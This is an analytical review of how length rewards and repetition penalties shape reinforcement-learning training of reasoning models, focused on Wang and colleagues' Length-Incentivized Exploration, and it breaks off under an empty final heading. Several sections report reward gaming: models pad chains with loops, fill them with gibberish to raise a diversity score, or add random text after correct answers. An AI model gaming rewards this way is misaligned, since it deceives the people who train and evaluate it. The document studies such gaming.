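The recipe can't be the whole cause of the repetition. A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was trained with a similar recipe. Another model reviewed 600 of its correct mathematics answers that contained some flawed or unnecessary text, and did not classify repetition as the main fault in any of them.

To repair the smaller model, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 25,869 correct answers saved from its own training, using only the passages that a reviewing model judged worth imitating. The share of answers with five or more boxes fell from 84.5% to 21.5%, and average accuracy rose from 52.1% to 63.7%. The gain came entirely from the two AIME sets. On the third contest, HMMT, accuracy slipped from 62.2% to 61.7%, so the repetition had probably done little harm there. The AIME gains may be due as much to training on good solutions as to the reduced repetition.

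## The 2026 experiment that measured the trade

Yeo and colleagues saw a length reward lead to repetition, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus became more accurate as its answers grew longer, but neither team tracked accuracy and repetition in the same run. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues tracked both while training Qwen3-4B-Base, an open four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with a small length reward for wrong answers. Accuracy rose, and so did the number of distinct contexts in each chain of thought, but the distinct-context ratio fell. Their full method, Length-Incentivized Exploration, adds a repetition penalty, which the next section covers.

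### The argument for rewarding length

The argument starts from the theory of exploration in reinforcement learning. In the simplest setting, a program chooses again and again among several options whose average rewards it doesn't know. A standard rule picks the option a with the highest value of

$$\hat R(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n(a)}}$$

Here R̂(a) is the average reward from that option so far, n(a) is how many times the program has tried it, and t is the total number of tries. The square root is a bonus for rarely tried options. With this rule, the total loss from not always choosing the best option grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries. Wang and colleagues conclude that good exploration means visiting many different states. They apply this to a single chain of thought and use the distinct-context count as the number of states visited.

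The mathematical guarantee does not carry over to chains of thought. The rule works because the program gets a reward after every try and learns which options are worth repeating. A chain of thought gets a reward only at the end, so a run of ten tokens has no reward of its own. The theory is therefore only an analogy here, and experiments have to show whether chains with more distinct contexts reach more correct answers.

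Wang and colleagues then point out that a chain cannot contain more distinct contexts than tokens. This is true by definition, since each token completes at most one new ten-token run. But length only sets the maximum, and a chain can contain far fewer distinct contexts. A 4,000-token chain with a ratio of 0.80 has 3,200 distinct contexts, and could have 800 more without getting longer.

Their other argument, that long chains are exponentially unlikely, assumes that the model stops with a probability of at least ε at every token. They justify this by noting that the function that produces a language model's probabilities never outputs exactly zero. But ε can be no larger than the smallest stopping probability anywhere in the chain, which is practically zero in the middle of a word or formula. If ε is one in a million, instead of the one in a thousand used earlier, the argument only shows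 that the chance of reaching 8,000 tokens is at most 99.2%.

So the proof doesn't establish that long chains are rare, although they may be in practice. Wang and colleagues also plot how many chains have ended by each token, for the base model and two trained versions, and take this as evidence that few chains get very long. But training can change the stopping probabilities even without a length reward. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*) trained the same base model with a reward for correct answers only. After training, its answers to AIME 2024 problems averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

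### Pilot runs without a length reward

Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward for correctness alone, once with GRPO and once with GSPO. The GRPO run lasted about 500 steps and the GSPO run about 600, with 128 mathematics problems per step. Average accuracy on five sets of competition problems rose from 30.2% before this training to 43.6% after GRPO and 49.4% after GSPO.

Length and accuracy levelled off together with GRPO, while length kept growing slowly with GSPO. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that ordinary training gets stuck at short chains.

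The training settings could also explain Wang and colleagues' plateau. Nohara and colleagues found that answers from a smaller base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, got shorter with 16 updates per batch of answers and longer with only one. The more updates a trainer makes from one batch, the further the model moves from the version that wrote the answers. Wang and colleagues list 16 updates per batch too.

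During each run, the correlation between length and distinct contexts was 0.977 with GRPO and 0.964 with GSPO. Wang and colleagues read this as support for their theory, but the number of distinct contexts is the length multiplied by the ratio, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed while the ratio stays near 1. If chains grow steadily from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens while the ratio falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.80, the correlation is above 0.99. Even if the ratio fell by half, to 0.475, the correlation would still be 0.93. A correlation of 0.96 is therefore possible even with a lot of padding.

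The correlation between distinct contexts and accuracy was lower, at 0.587 with GRPO and 0.777 with GSPO. Distinct contexts and accuracy both rose during training, so the correlation is weak evidence that one caused the other.

The ratio fell in both runs, although neither reward depended on length. Wang and colleagues plot it on a scale from 80% to 96%, so it can't have fallen by much more than 15 percentage points. They conclude that the model filled the extra space with repetition instead of new reasoning. Some decline is normal in longer mathematical texts, but another of their runs suggests that length alone would not have caused this one. In that run, they trained a version of Qwen3-4B that Alibaba had already tuned to answer questions. Its chains grew over a similar range, up to about 4,000 tokens, but its ratio stayed between roughly 96% and 98%. The comparison is not exact, because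 the training problems were different.

### How a very small reward can dominate

As described earlier, the length reward applies only to wrong answers that are shorter than a target:

$$R_{\text{len}} = -\frac{0.3}{9000}\,(L_{\text{target}} - L), \qquad L_{\text{target}} = L_{\text{ref}} + \Delta L$$

L_ref is the length of the untrained model's answer to the same question, and ΔL is a fixed increase. Each missing token subtracts 1/30,000 of a point, while a correct answer adds a full point.

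For example, if the untrained model wrote 1,000 tokens and the increase is 500, the target is 1,500 tokens. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.017 points. Padding it to 1,500 tokens recovers that loss, which is less than 2% of the gain from solving the question.

On questions that the model sometimes solves, the length reward has about as little effect as its size suggests. For example, the model might give two correct answers out of eight, five wrong answers of 1,000 tokens and one wrong answer of 1,500. The long wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.55 and the short ones get −0.58, so training discourages them almost equally.

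If all eight answers are wrong, the same reward becomes the whole training signal, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its small size, as it did with the linear reward. If seven answers have 1,000 tokens and one has 1,500, the long one gets an advantage of 2.65, as much as a lone correct answer would get. It would get the same advantage with only 1,010 tokens.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation for additional rewards in general, unless their weight is so small that the spread in rewards is comparable to the tiny constant that keeps the division stable. The paper's main reward is for agreeing with the majority of the group, but the calculation is the same for a group in which every answer is wrong.

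The division also magnifies chance differences. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the minimum error that noise adds to GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Eight answers to an unsolved question differ in length partly by chance, and after the division those differences affect the update as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does on other questions.

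The length reward stops having an effect once all eight wrong answers reach the target, because they then score the same and their advantages return to zero. But the linear reward of Chen and colleagues keeps favouring longer answers up to the limit.

### Training with the length reward alone

To test the length reward by itself, Wang and colleagues added it to GSPO without the repetition penalty and compared the run with plain GSPO. The number of distinct contexts rose quickly and accuracy improved, but the chains became extremely long and the ratio dropped steeply. Wang and colleagues call the added text "thought padding".

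The curves give only rough sizes. Their scales run from 20% to 100% for the ratio, up to 8,000 tokens for length, and up to 2,400 for distinct contexts. An 8,000-token chain with 2,400 distinct contexts would have a ratio of 30%. So at the worst point of the run, more than half of the text in an average chain was probably copied from earlier in the chain.

Accuracy may not have risen smoothly either. The accuracy axis starts at 20%, compared with 32% in the plot of plain GSPO against the full method, which suggests a sharp drop at some stage. Wang and colleagues also describe the full method's gains as the most stable of all the variants. They show the length-only run as curves and give no benchmark scores for it, so the size of its gain is uncertain.

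The length reward is zero for chains that go far beyond the target, so it neither directly explains nor penalises them. When all eight answers are wrong, an answer that loops until it reaches the limit scores the same as one that stops just after the target. As suggested earlier for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model that has learned not to stop on difficult questions may overshoot, especially if it keeps going by looping.

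The comparison with plain GSPO is better evidence for a causal effect than Microsoft's single run, although each curve seems to come from one training run. It shows that adding the reward changed the outcome, but it doesn't show that longer chains were the reason. The reward also produces updates from questions that plain GSPO learns nothing from, which might help or harm the model in other ways. A run that gave wrong answers small random rewards would separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not describe one.

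*Learn to Explore In-Context via Reinforcement Learning*, which appears to be a later version of the paper, is more cautious about length. Its abstract calls length a "proxy" for exploration and warns that simply encouraging longer reasoning leads to repetition.

### Raising the target by 100, 500 and 8,000 tokens

Wang and colleagues also varied the increase ΔL, which they describe as controlling how fast chains grow. With increases of 100 and 500 tokens, length and accuracy grew steadily. With an increase of 8,000 tokens, training became unstable and the model fell into repetition loops, which made its reasoning worse. They explain that the model could not yet reason at such lengths, so it repeated itself to satisfy the reward.

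The formula suggests a different role for ΔL, which is to set the length at which training stops pushing towards longer answers on unsolved questions. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and have between 800 and 1,200 tokens. Raising the target from 1,500 to 9,000 tokens lowers every reward by 0.25 points. The mean also falls by 0.25 and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages don't change. On unsolved questions, the increase therefore doesn't affect how hard training pushes towards longer answers until some answers reach 1,500 tokens.

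With an increase of 8,000 tokens, the push for longer answers practically never ended. The limit was 8,192 tokens, so the target was out of reach for any question on which the untrained model had written more than 192. The reward for wrong answers therefore in effect rose linearly with length up to the limit, and the wrong answers that scored best were those that the limit cut off. For example, if the untrained model wrote 1,000 tokens, the target would be 9,000. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens would lose 0.27 points, while one that ran to the limit would lose only 0.03.

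The effect of an increase of only 100 tokens is harder to explain. Noisy targets may be one reason. In the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues found that the standard deviation of answer lengths for the same question was 1.10 times the mean. If the smaller and the larger base model are alike in this, one sampled answer is a poor guide to the usual length. Some targets would have been several times as long as a typical answer, and others too short to have any effect.

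Another possible reason is that a small push from the length reward early in training led the model to write a few long correct answers that it would not otherwise have written. The outcome reward could then have reinforced those answers, and the growth would have continued without further help. Wang and colleagues hoped for this effect, but they don't report how often it happened.

The paper does not say whether these tests used the repetition penalty. They probably did, because the ratio's scale goes down only to 72%, compared with 20% for the length-only run. If so, the loops at an increase of 8,000 appeared despite the penalty.

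### How accuracy and repetition can rise together

Accuracy and repetition can increase in the same run if they increase on different questions. In a hypothetical example, the model is capable of solving only half of the questions. Training adds a second attempt or a check to its answers on those questions, and mostly repeated text to its answers on the rest.

| Questions | Mean length | Ratio | Distinct contexts | Accuracy |
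|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach, before | 1,500 | 0.95 | 1,425 | 60% |
| Within reach, after | 2,500 | 0.93 | 2,325 | 70% |
| Out of reach, before | 2,500 | 0.95 | 2,375 | 0% |
| Out of reach, after | 7,500 | 0.34 | 2,550 | 0% |
| All, before | 2,000 | 0.95 | 1,900 | 30% |
| All, after | 5,000 | 0.64 | 2,438 | 35% |

On average, accuracy and the number of distinct contexts rose and the ratio fell, as in the length-only run. But five sixths of the added tokens went to questions that the model still failed.

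Measurements by He and colleagues support this division. They compared answers of different lengths to the same question, using models they had not yet trained. Accuracy was high at almost any length on easy questions and low at any length on the hardest ones. Length mattered mainly for questions that the models sometimes solved, where accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct answer. The length reward of Wang and colleagues is therefore strongest on the questions where He and colleagues found that length matters least. However, a model can become able to solve a question as it improves, and measurements taken before training would not capture that.

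Repetition can also be harmless within a correct answer. If the model solves a problem and then writes the solution out again, it still gets the full outcome reward as long as it finishes within the limit. The model had even more room at test time, when the limit was 32,000 tokens instead of 8,192. Accuracy also rose under plain GSPO, so ordinary learning accounts for part of the improvement in the length-only run.

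### Whether length itself raises accuracy

Long answers usually look worse than short ones in a simple comparison. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers per problem and found that longer answers were less often correct, even among answers to the same problem. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that the pattern depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 93.3% among fairly short answers and fell to 44.4% in the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy in the longest tenth was 84.4%, a few points below its peak.

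These comparisons don't show that length does harm, because a model writes more when it is struggling, and a bad start can make an answer both long and wrong. *Re²* tested this by cutting answers off partway and letting the model continue from there. After a poor start, the model rarely recovered, and the further it had gone in the wrong direction, the more likely it was to fail.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (November 2026) separates this selection effect from changes within a chain. On MATH-500, average accuracy among unfinished chains fell after about 2,000 tokens because the chains that were going well had finished and dropped out of the comparison. The chains still in progress were improving, by 8.5 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 20.0 points for one with seven billion.

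*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* holds the content of the reasoning fixed by comparing, for each of 25 models, pairs of answers to the same question that follow the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. For Qwen3-4B in its thinking mode, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, but it nearly disappeared among answers with the same plan. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answers were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500. The main exceptions were a family of small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose longer answers were 1.9 points more accurate, and non-reasoning models on easier school problems.

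In the extra text of the longer answers, checking a step was more common when the longer answer won than when it lost, in both the distilled models and the independently trained ones. Restating or elaborating a step was no more common. This is good evidence that padding alone does not improve accuracy. But the experiment reveals little about exploration, the kind of length Wang and colleagues wanted to encourage, because a chain that switches from one plan to another would not match its shorter partner.

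In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), training methods that made answers 11% and 14% longer raised accuracy on new tasks by 2.3 and 2.1 points, while methods that made them 2% and 7% shorter lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points. But the methods differ in much more than length. When models explored during training, the most successful method produced 17% more text than ordinary sampling and gained 4.9 points, while another produced 27% more and gained only 2.9.

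Nohara and colleagues kept the training setup the same and mainly varied the length penalty. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they subtracted a small amount from the reward for every token, and more on questions that the model usually answered correctly. Stronger penalties led to shorter answers. On AIME 2024, the best of these models scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the model trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The gap is only about one and a half problems out of 30, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same rise and fall in accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems and on programming tasks.

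The pattern did not hold in every case. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four sets, accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base rose with length over the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the model without a penalty did as well as the best penalised one, or slightly better. Nohara and colleagues suggest that harder problems have a higher optimal length, which the models' longest answers had not reached.

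In most cases, the most common answer to a problem was correct more often as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of individual answers had stopped rising or had begun to fall. The most common answer can be right even when most answers are wrong, for example if 30 of 64 answers are correct and the other 34 are scattered over many different results. Someone who takes a majority vote over many samples might therefore prefer longer chains than someone who samples only once.

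Nohara and colleagues didn't measure repetition, so loops may account for some of the scattered answers. They raised the test limit for the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens to check whether truncation caused the decline. Accuracy still fell at the longest lengths, and most answers that had exceeded the old limit also exceeded the new one, so many of them were probably never going to end.

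If accuracy peaks at an intermediate length, a length reward should help a model whose chains are still too short. Wang and colleagues' GSPO models produced chains that averaged no more than about 5,000 tokens, with or without the full method, while Nohara and colleagues found the best AIME 2024 result for the same base model at about 6,600 tokens. AIME problems need longer answers than average, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But they fit the target test, in which small increases raised accuracy and a target beyond the token limit led to loops.

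## Penalising repetition, and why paying for distinct text failed

To discourage padding, Wang and colleagues tried rewarding the distinct-context count instead of length, so that copied text added no reward. The model learned to write nonsense. A length reward combined with a penalty for contexts that recur too often worked better.

### Rewarding the distinct-context count

In the run with the direct reward, the number of distinct contexts rose sharply at first. Then the model began filling its chains with scrambled characters and irrelevant LaTeX symbols, and its accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

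The count is a good detector because it only has to distinguish ordinary reasoning from copied text. Suppose there are three chains of 8,000 tokens. The first makes a normal attempt of 2,000 tokens and then loops, so it has about 1,950 distinct contexts. The second reasons to the end and has 7,200, a ratio of 0.90. The third consists of random characters and has nearly 8,000. A model that hasn't been trained on the count hardly ever writes random characters, so the count ranks its chains sensibly. But training reinforces whatever scores highest, and random characters are much easier to write than a real argument and score higher, because a real argument has to restate equations and definitions.

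The direct reward also favours length, because each extra token of gibberish adds a new context. When all eight answers to a question are wrong, one that ends in random text can therefore get the same large advantage that a length reward gives a padded answer. The model presumably produces strange text now and then, which training can then reinforce.

Counting states works better when the model can't make them up. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises a language-model agent for receiving an observation it has already received. In one example, an agent trained without the penalty had to cool a mug but kept issuing a command to go where it already was, and the environment returned "Nothing happens." in 31 of its 50 steps. The agent trained with the penalty finished the task in eight steps. The environment produces these observations, so the agent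 has to do something different to get a new one, whereas in a chain of thought the model itself writes every state that the reward counts.

### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

Wang and colleagues don't say how large the direct reward was, or whether wrong answers also received it. An earlier experiment suggests that this matters. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers for differing from other answers to the same question. They measured difference by how few word sequences an answer shared with the others, and by the proportion of its formulas that appeared in none of them.

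When all answers, or only wrong ones, could earn this bonus, answers became extremely long and test accuracy dropped severely. A length penalty limited the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. The bonus helped only when Hu and colleagues restricted it to correct answers. They also capped it and reduced its weight during training. Their best version averaged 43.1% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 40.7% for GRPO without the bonus.

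Hu and colleagues' proof that the bonus cannot change which behaviour is optimal fails, because the classic theorem behind it requires the bonus terms to cancel out by the end, and here they don't. By their own derivation, the total bonus for a finished answer is its diversity multiplied by a discount, so an unusual answer earns more than an ordinary one that is equally correct. Without the proof's guarantee, one would expect runs like those in which accuracy collapsed.

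A correct final answer also doesn't rule out gibberish in the rest of the response. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained for both quality and diversity on school mathematics gave the correct answer and then added random text, which made its responses look more diverse. When the researchers multiplied the diversity score by the response's semantic similarity to the question, the model instead added random text superficially related to the question. The problem disappeared when they used a learned reward model that scored the whole response.

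### The penalty for recurring contexts

The remedy that Wang and colleagues adopted leaves the length reward for short wrong answers in place and subtracts points for heavy repetition. They print the penalty and the total reward as

$$R_{\text{red}} = -\beta \prod_t \mathbb{I}\big[N_t > \Theta\big], \qquad R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{len}} + \beta R_{\text{red}}$$

Here N_t is the number of times the ten-token run ending at position t occurs in the chain. The threshold Θ is 10, and the weight β is 0.6. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

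Taken literally, the product is 1 only if every run in the chain occurs more than ten times, and otherwise zero. It would be zero in the earlier example of a 2,000-token attempt followed by a 50-token phrase written 80 times, because the attempt contains many runs that occur only once. Most loops begin after some normal text, so the penalty as printed would almost never apply. But adding the penalty clearly changed how the models behaved in training, so the code almost certainly computes something else.

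The penalty is most likely a flat deduction applied once any run occurs more than ten times, since Wang and colleagues describe it as a hard threshold, but it could also be proportional to the share of repeated text. Its size is uncertain too, because β appears in both formulas. A flat deduction would be 0.6 points if β counts once and 0.36 if it counts twice. In the README of their published code, Wang and colleagues repeat the formula for the total reward and describe the penalty only as discouraging repetitive tokens.

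A flat deduction of either size would outweigh anything the model could gain by padding. At 1/30,000 of a point per token, the model would need 10,800 additional tokens to recover 0.36 points, and the limit was 8,192. A correct answer with a loop would still score at least 0.4, and a wrong answer can't score above zero, so this penalty would never rank a wrong answer above a correct one, whereas the penalty in HAPO could.

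It also discourages padding in correct answers more than Microsoft's penalty does. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and one of the correct answers loops. If we ignore the small length reward, the clean answer gets an advantage of 2.44 and the looping one gets 0.67. With the smaller deduction, they get 2.17 and 1.19. With Microsoft's penalty, the advantages were 1.78 and 1.68 in a similar example.

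Like other threshold rules, the penalty misses milder repetition. Up to nine tenths of a chain can be copied text without triggering it. A flat deduction also does not discourage further repetition once a chain has crossed the threshold, because 11 copies receive the same penalty as 100.

The length reward stops at the target and the penalty starts only after ten copies, so maximising the two together is not equivalent to maximising the distinct-context count, although Wang and colleagues argue that it is. The difference probably helps, since maximising the count directly had led to gibberish. Random text still avoids the penalty, but it gets no more reward than any other text of the same length.

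### Length reward alone, penalty alone, and both

Wang and colleagues added each part of the reward to GSPO separately, then both together. With the length reward alone, chains became extremely long and the distinct-context ratio fell sharply. The penalty alone kept the ratio high, but the chains stayed short. The ratio was probably high partly because short chains have less earlier text to repeat.

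With both parts, length and the number of distinct contexts grew steadily, and accuracy was the highest and most stable of all the variants. The ratio still dropped early in training compared with plain GSPO, so the penalty did not prevent padding at that stage. It's unclear how much of the final gain comes from the penalty, because there are no benchmark scores for the separate parts.

### Benchmark scores

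The full method raised average accuracy at all three sizes of the Qwen3 base models. One average covers five sets of mathematics problems. The other covers school science questions (ARC-c), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a broad set of exam questions (MMLU-Pro).

| Model | Mathematics, GSPO | Mathematics, full method | Other subjects, GSPO | Other subjects, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
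| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.6% | 38.2% | 49.5% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.4% | 53.8% | 66.1% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 56.3% | 58.8% | 70.5% | 73.4% |

The four-billion-parameter model gained most on AIME 2025, rising from 20.5% to 26.7%, while its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 48.5% to 47.5%. In mathematics, the gain shrank from 7.6 points for the smallest model to 2.5 for the largest, possibly because the length reward applies only to wrong answers, and larger models give fewer of them.

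According to the body of the paper, the four-billion-parameter model's average score outside mathematics rose from 62.7% to 67.1%, but the individual benchmark scores average 66.1% and 67.6%, as in the table. The abstract reports gains of 4.4 points in mathematics and 2.7 points elsewhere. The mathematics gain matches the GSPO results, but the other matches the GRPO results, where the average outside mathematics rose from 63.0% to 65.7%.

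With GRPO, the method raised the mathematics average from 43.6% to 46.9%, although AIME 2025 fell from 18.7% to 16.4%. Adding the method to a version of GRPO with a higher limit on how far token probabilities can rise in each update raised the mathematics average from 49.9% to 52.6% and left the average outside mathematics at 66.1%. Raising that limit alone had increased GRPO's mathematics average by 6.3 points, more than the full method added to any run on this model.

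The method also raised the average mathematics score from 68.2% to 70.2% for a version of Qwen3-4B that Alibaba had already tuned, and from 22.6% to 25.6% for a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Each result appears to come from a single training run, but the average rose in all seven comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance.

Wang and colleagues then trained the four-billion-parameter model further with a limit of 12,000 tokens, and its mathematics average rose from 53.8% to 56.3%. They did not give plain GSPO the same additional training, so some of this gain may not be due to the length reward.

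### How much repetition to allow

Wang and colleagues compared three thresholds for the penalty, using the version of GRPO with the higher limit:

| Threshold | Average on five mathematics sets | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| no length reward or penalty | 49.9% | 22.2% | 54.1% |
| more than 6 occurrences | 51.5% | 21.5% | 55.4% |
| more than 10 occurrences | 52.7% | 24.5% | 54.1% |
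| more than 15 occurrences | 51.5% | 22.4% | 56.0% |

They suggest that a threshold of 6 penalises useful repetition and a threshold of 15 lets too much padding through. The first claim is plausible because a solution that simplifies a long fraction over seven lines, with the numerator unchanged, can easily repeat the same ten tokens seven times.

But the scores only weakly support this explanation. The best average is only 1.2 points above the others, and on AIME 2025 the strict threshold is 0.7 points below the baseline, which is about a fifth of one problem on a 30-problem test. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a threshold of 10 did worst of the three. It's safer to conclude that the method raised the average at all three thresholds.

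The penalty's weight had even less effect on accuracy, which was nearly identical with β at 0.3 and 0.6. When all the answers to a question are wrong and have reached their target length, only the penalty distinguishes them, so its weight cancels out, just as the length reward's weight does. The weight matters on other questions, and the larger value led to shorter chains.

Any fixed threshold treats useful and useless repetition alike. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, show why this is a problem in a related case, where models copy text from the question into their chains. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 arithmetic problems hidden in 64,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. When less than 40% of the ten-token runs in a chain came from the question, accuracy was 55–64% and chains were about 21,000 tokens long. With more copying, accuracy fell to 11% and eventually to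 zero, while chains grew to more than 58,000 tokens. Yet chains with correct answers copied more of the relevant passages than chains with wrong answers, and copied less overall only because they took much less of the irrelevant text.

Fang and colleagues therefore added a reward for copying relevant passages and a penalty for copying irrelevant ones. Average accuracy was up to 4.6 points higher than with a reward for correct answers alone, and the chains became shorter. The reward could in principle encourage a new kind of padding, in which a model copies the relevant passages again and again. It also requires labels for the relevant passages, which they obtained by choosing passages first and then having a model write questions about them. Nobody has comparable labels for which lines of a mathematical argument are worth restating.

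### Whether the longer chains explore more

Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 in thinking mode to look for signs of exploration in the chains of thought. It counted 103 cases of backtracking in the GSPO model's answers and 121 with the full method, an increase of 17%. Verifying results, setting subgoals and listing cases also became more common.

These are raw counts, and the chains had also become longer. In another pair of runs, starting from a model fine-tuned on 4,000 worked solutions, chains levelled off at about 5,000 tokens with GSPO and grew past 7,000 with the full method. If chains grew by a similar 40% in the runs where backtracking was counted, the model backtracked less often per token than before.

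Claude also diagrammed the reasoning in 40 samples from AIME. The average depth, or longest line of argument, rose from 13.8 to 14.75 steps. The average width, a measure of how much the reasoning branches, rose from 2.15 to 2.30. Wang and colleagues take the greater width as evidence that the model was not merely padding, but they give no margin of error, and both increases are only about 7%. Claude may also have counted a reworded second attempt as a new branch, and the paper reports no human check of its diagrams.

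In the paper's printed example, the GSPO model follows a single line of argument to a wrong answer, 324. With the full method, the model tries another approach, using polar form, finds a calculation error and arrives at the correct answer, 540. The example was picked from problems that only the full method solved, so it shows that useful exploration occurred but not how common it was. The benchmark scores are better evidence that at least some of the additional text was useful.

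### Later remedies

No other team appears to have repeated the full experiment. *Learn to Explore In-Context via Reinforcement Learning*, apparently the later version, still reports a 4.4-point gain in mathematics. It describes direct optimisation of the variety of contexts as "intractable".

Nie and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of what an n-gram penalty contributes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions about a supplied text. When the final answer was correct, they rewarded the model for each sentence in its chain of thought that agreed with the text. The model exploited this by writing true sentences that added nothing.

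They responded with two penalties. The first is for repeated n-grams. The second compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one and, if the two are nearly identical in meaning, subtracts 0.2 points for each time the chain has returned to that earlier sentence. A true sentence earns 1 point, so a few restatements lose little, but a loop earns nothing by its fifth return.

The average answer score was 62.3 with both penalties, 61.1 without the sentence penalty and 54.7 without the n-gram penalty. Scores varied by less than a point over five runs, so the n-gram penalty clearly helped. However, rewarding every sentence encourages repetition more than the small length reward Wang and colleagues used, so their penalty may have contributed less.

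Some researchers still reward variety, but in ways that are harder to exploit. *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the different candidate answers in a chain and the phrases that mark a change of approach, and caps each part of the reward. The resulting score correlated only moderately (0.57) with a measure of how much the segments of a chain differed in meaning. However, the caps mean that a model soon gains nothing by adding more of these phrases.

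*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a bonus to correct answers if a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning assigns their reasoning a low probability. The bonus restored some of the model's ability to try alternatives and abandon them. But it depends on the reasoning as a whole, so a correct answer followed by random text might also earn it.

He and colleagues changed the length reward itself. For each question, they sort the eight sampled answers by length and compare the accuracy of the longer half with that of the shorter half. The reward favours longer answers if the longer half is more accurate, and shorter answers if the shorter half is. When all eight answers are wrong, both halves have an accuracy of zero, so length has no effect on the reward. This removes the incentive to pad answers on the questions where that incentive had been strongest, but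 it also means that length is no longer used to encourage exploration where the model has not yet found a correct answer.

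## Whether separate answers also become alike

A model that never repeats itself within a chain of thought can still give almost the same answer at every attempt, a problem called mode collapse. In training, a collapsed model rarely finds a better method, and at test time extra attempts add little. In the experiments so far, whether longer chains make mode collapse worse depends on what made them longer.

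### Four nearly identical answers

Suppose a model answers a question about a quadratic equation four times. Each answer has 100 tokens, factors the equation in the same way and repeats no 4-gram. The last three answers differ from the first by one word in the middle, a different word each time. Each answer has 97 4-grams, all different, which gives a ratio of 1.00. The four answers together have 97 + 3 × 4 = 109 different 4-grams out of 388, which gives a pooled ratio of 0.28.

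The pooled ratio also falls when individual answers repeat themselves. If each of four answers consists of a different ten-token phrase repeated ten times, together they have 40 different 4-grams out of 388, a pooled ratio of 0.10, although they share no text. Dividing the pooled ratio by the average of the answers' individual ratios separates repetition within answers from similarity between them. The result is 0.28 for the near-copies, close to the minimum of 0.25 for four answers, and 1.00 for the answers that repeat a phrase.

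Entropy can be measured without comparing answers. The lower it is, the more often the model picks the same next token, but small uncertainties add up over a long chain. If the most likely token always has a probability of 99.9%, the model picks it at every step in 37% of 1,000-token answers but in only 0.03% of 8,000-token answers. At the same entropy per token, longer chains therefore have more chances to diverge, though many of the differences may only be in wording.

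Another measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. Suppose two models are both right 25% of the time. If the first has a 25% chance of solving any question on each attempt, its pass@4 is 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%. If the second always solves the same quarter of the questions and never the rest, its pass@4 is 25%. But a high pass@k doesn't require different methods, because a model that solves every question the same way on each attempt scores 100%.

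These measures can give conflicting results. In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. One was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until a group contains both right and wrong answers. Another, also called ExTra, gives a bonus to correct answers that differ in meaning from earlier ones, and restarts some failed attempts from a promising point partway through.

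| Method | Pooled 4-gram ratio | Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | Spread in meaning (higher is more varied) | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.54 | 82.84 | 4.29 | 66.4% |
| DAPO | 0.59 | 81.63 | 4.47 | 63.6% |
| ExTra | 0.58 | 80.60 | 4.98 | 73.2% |

DAPO's answers were more varied than GRPO's on all three text measures, yet its pass@16 was lower. Hu, Jia and colleagues point out that 4-gram counts mostly reflect wording, but DAPO's answers were also more varied than GRPO's on their measure of meaning. Pass@k also depends on a model's accuracy, so it can fall while variety rises. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model preserved more variety but lowered pass@8.

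*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) used another model to sort correct solutions by approach. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of different approaches in every setting, even with two methods that reward variety, including the one by Hu, Zhang and colleagues described in the previous section. Those methods can produce solutions that differ from each other but use fewer strategies.

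One reason for the loss is that an outcome reward gives correct answers the same score, whatever method they use. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) predicts that under GRPO, the shares of equally good methods drift at random. A method that the model happens to sample more often gets more reinforcement, and a rare one can disappear by chance. In *DRA-GRPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether answers that differed more in meaning also differed more in reward. They found no significant correlation for over 80% of questions, but a test on a handful of answers per question would detect only strong correlations.

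### Entropy with a length reward

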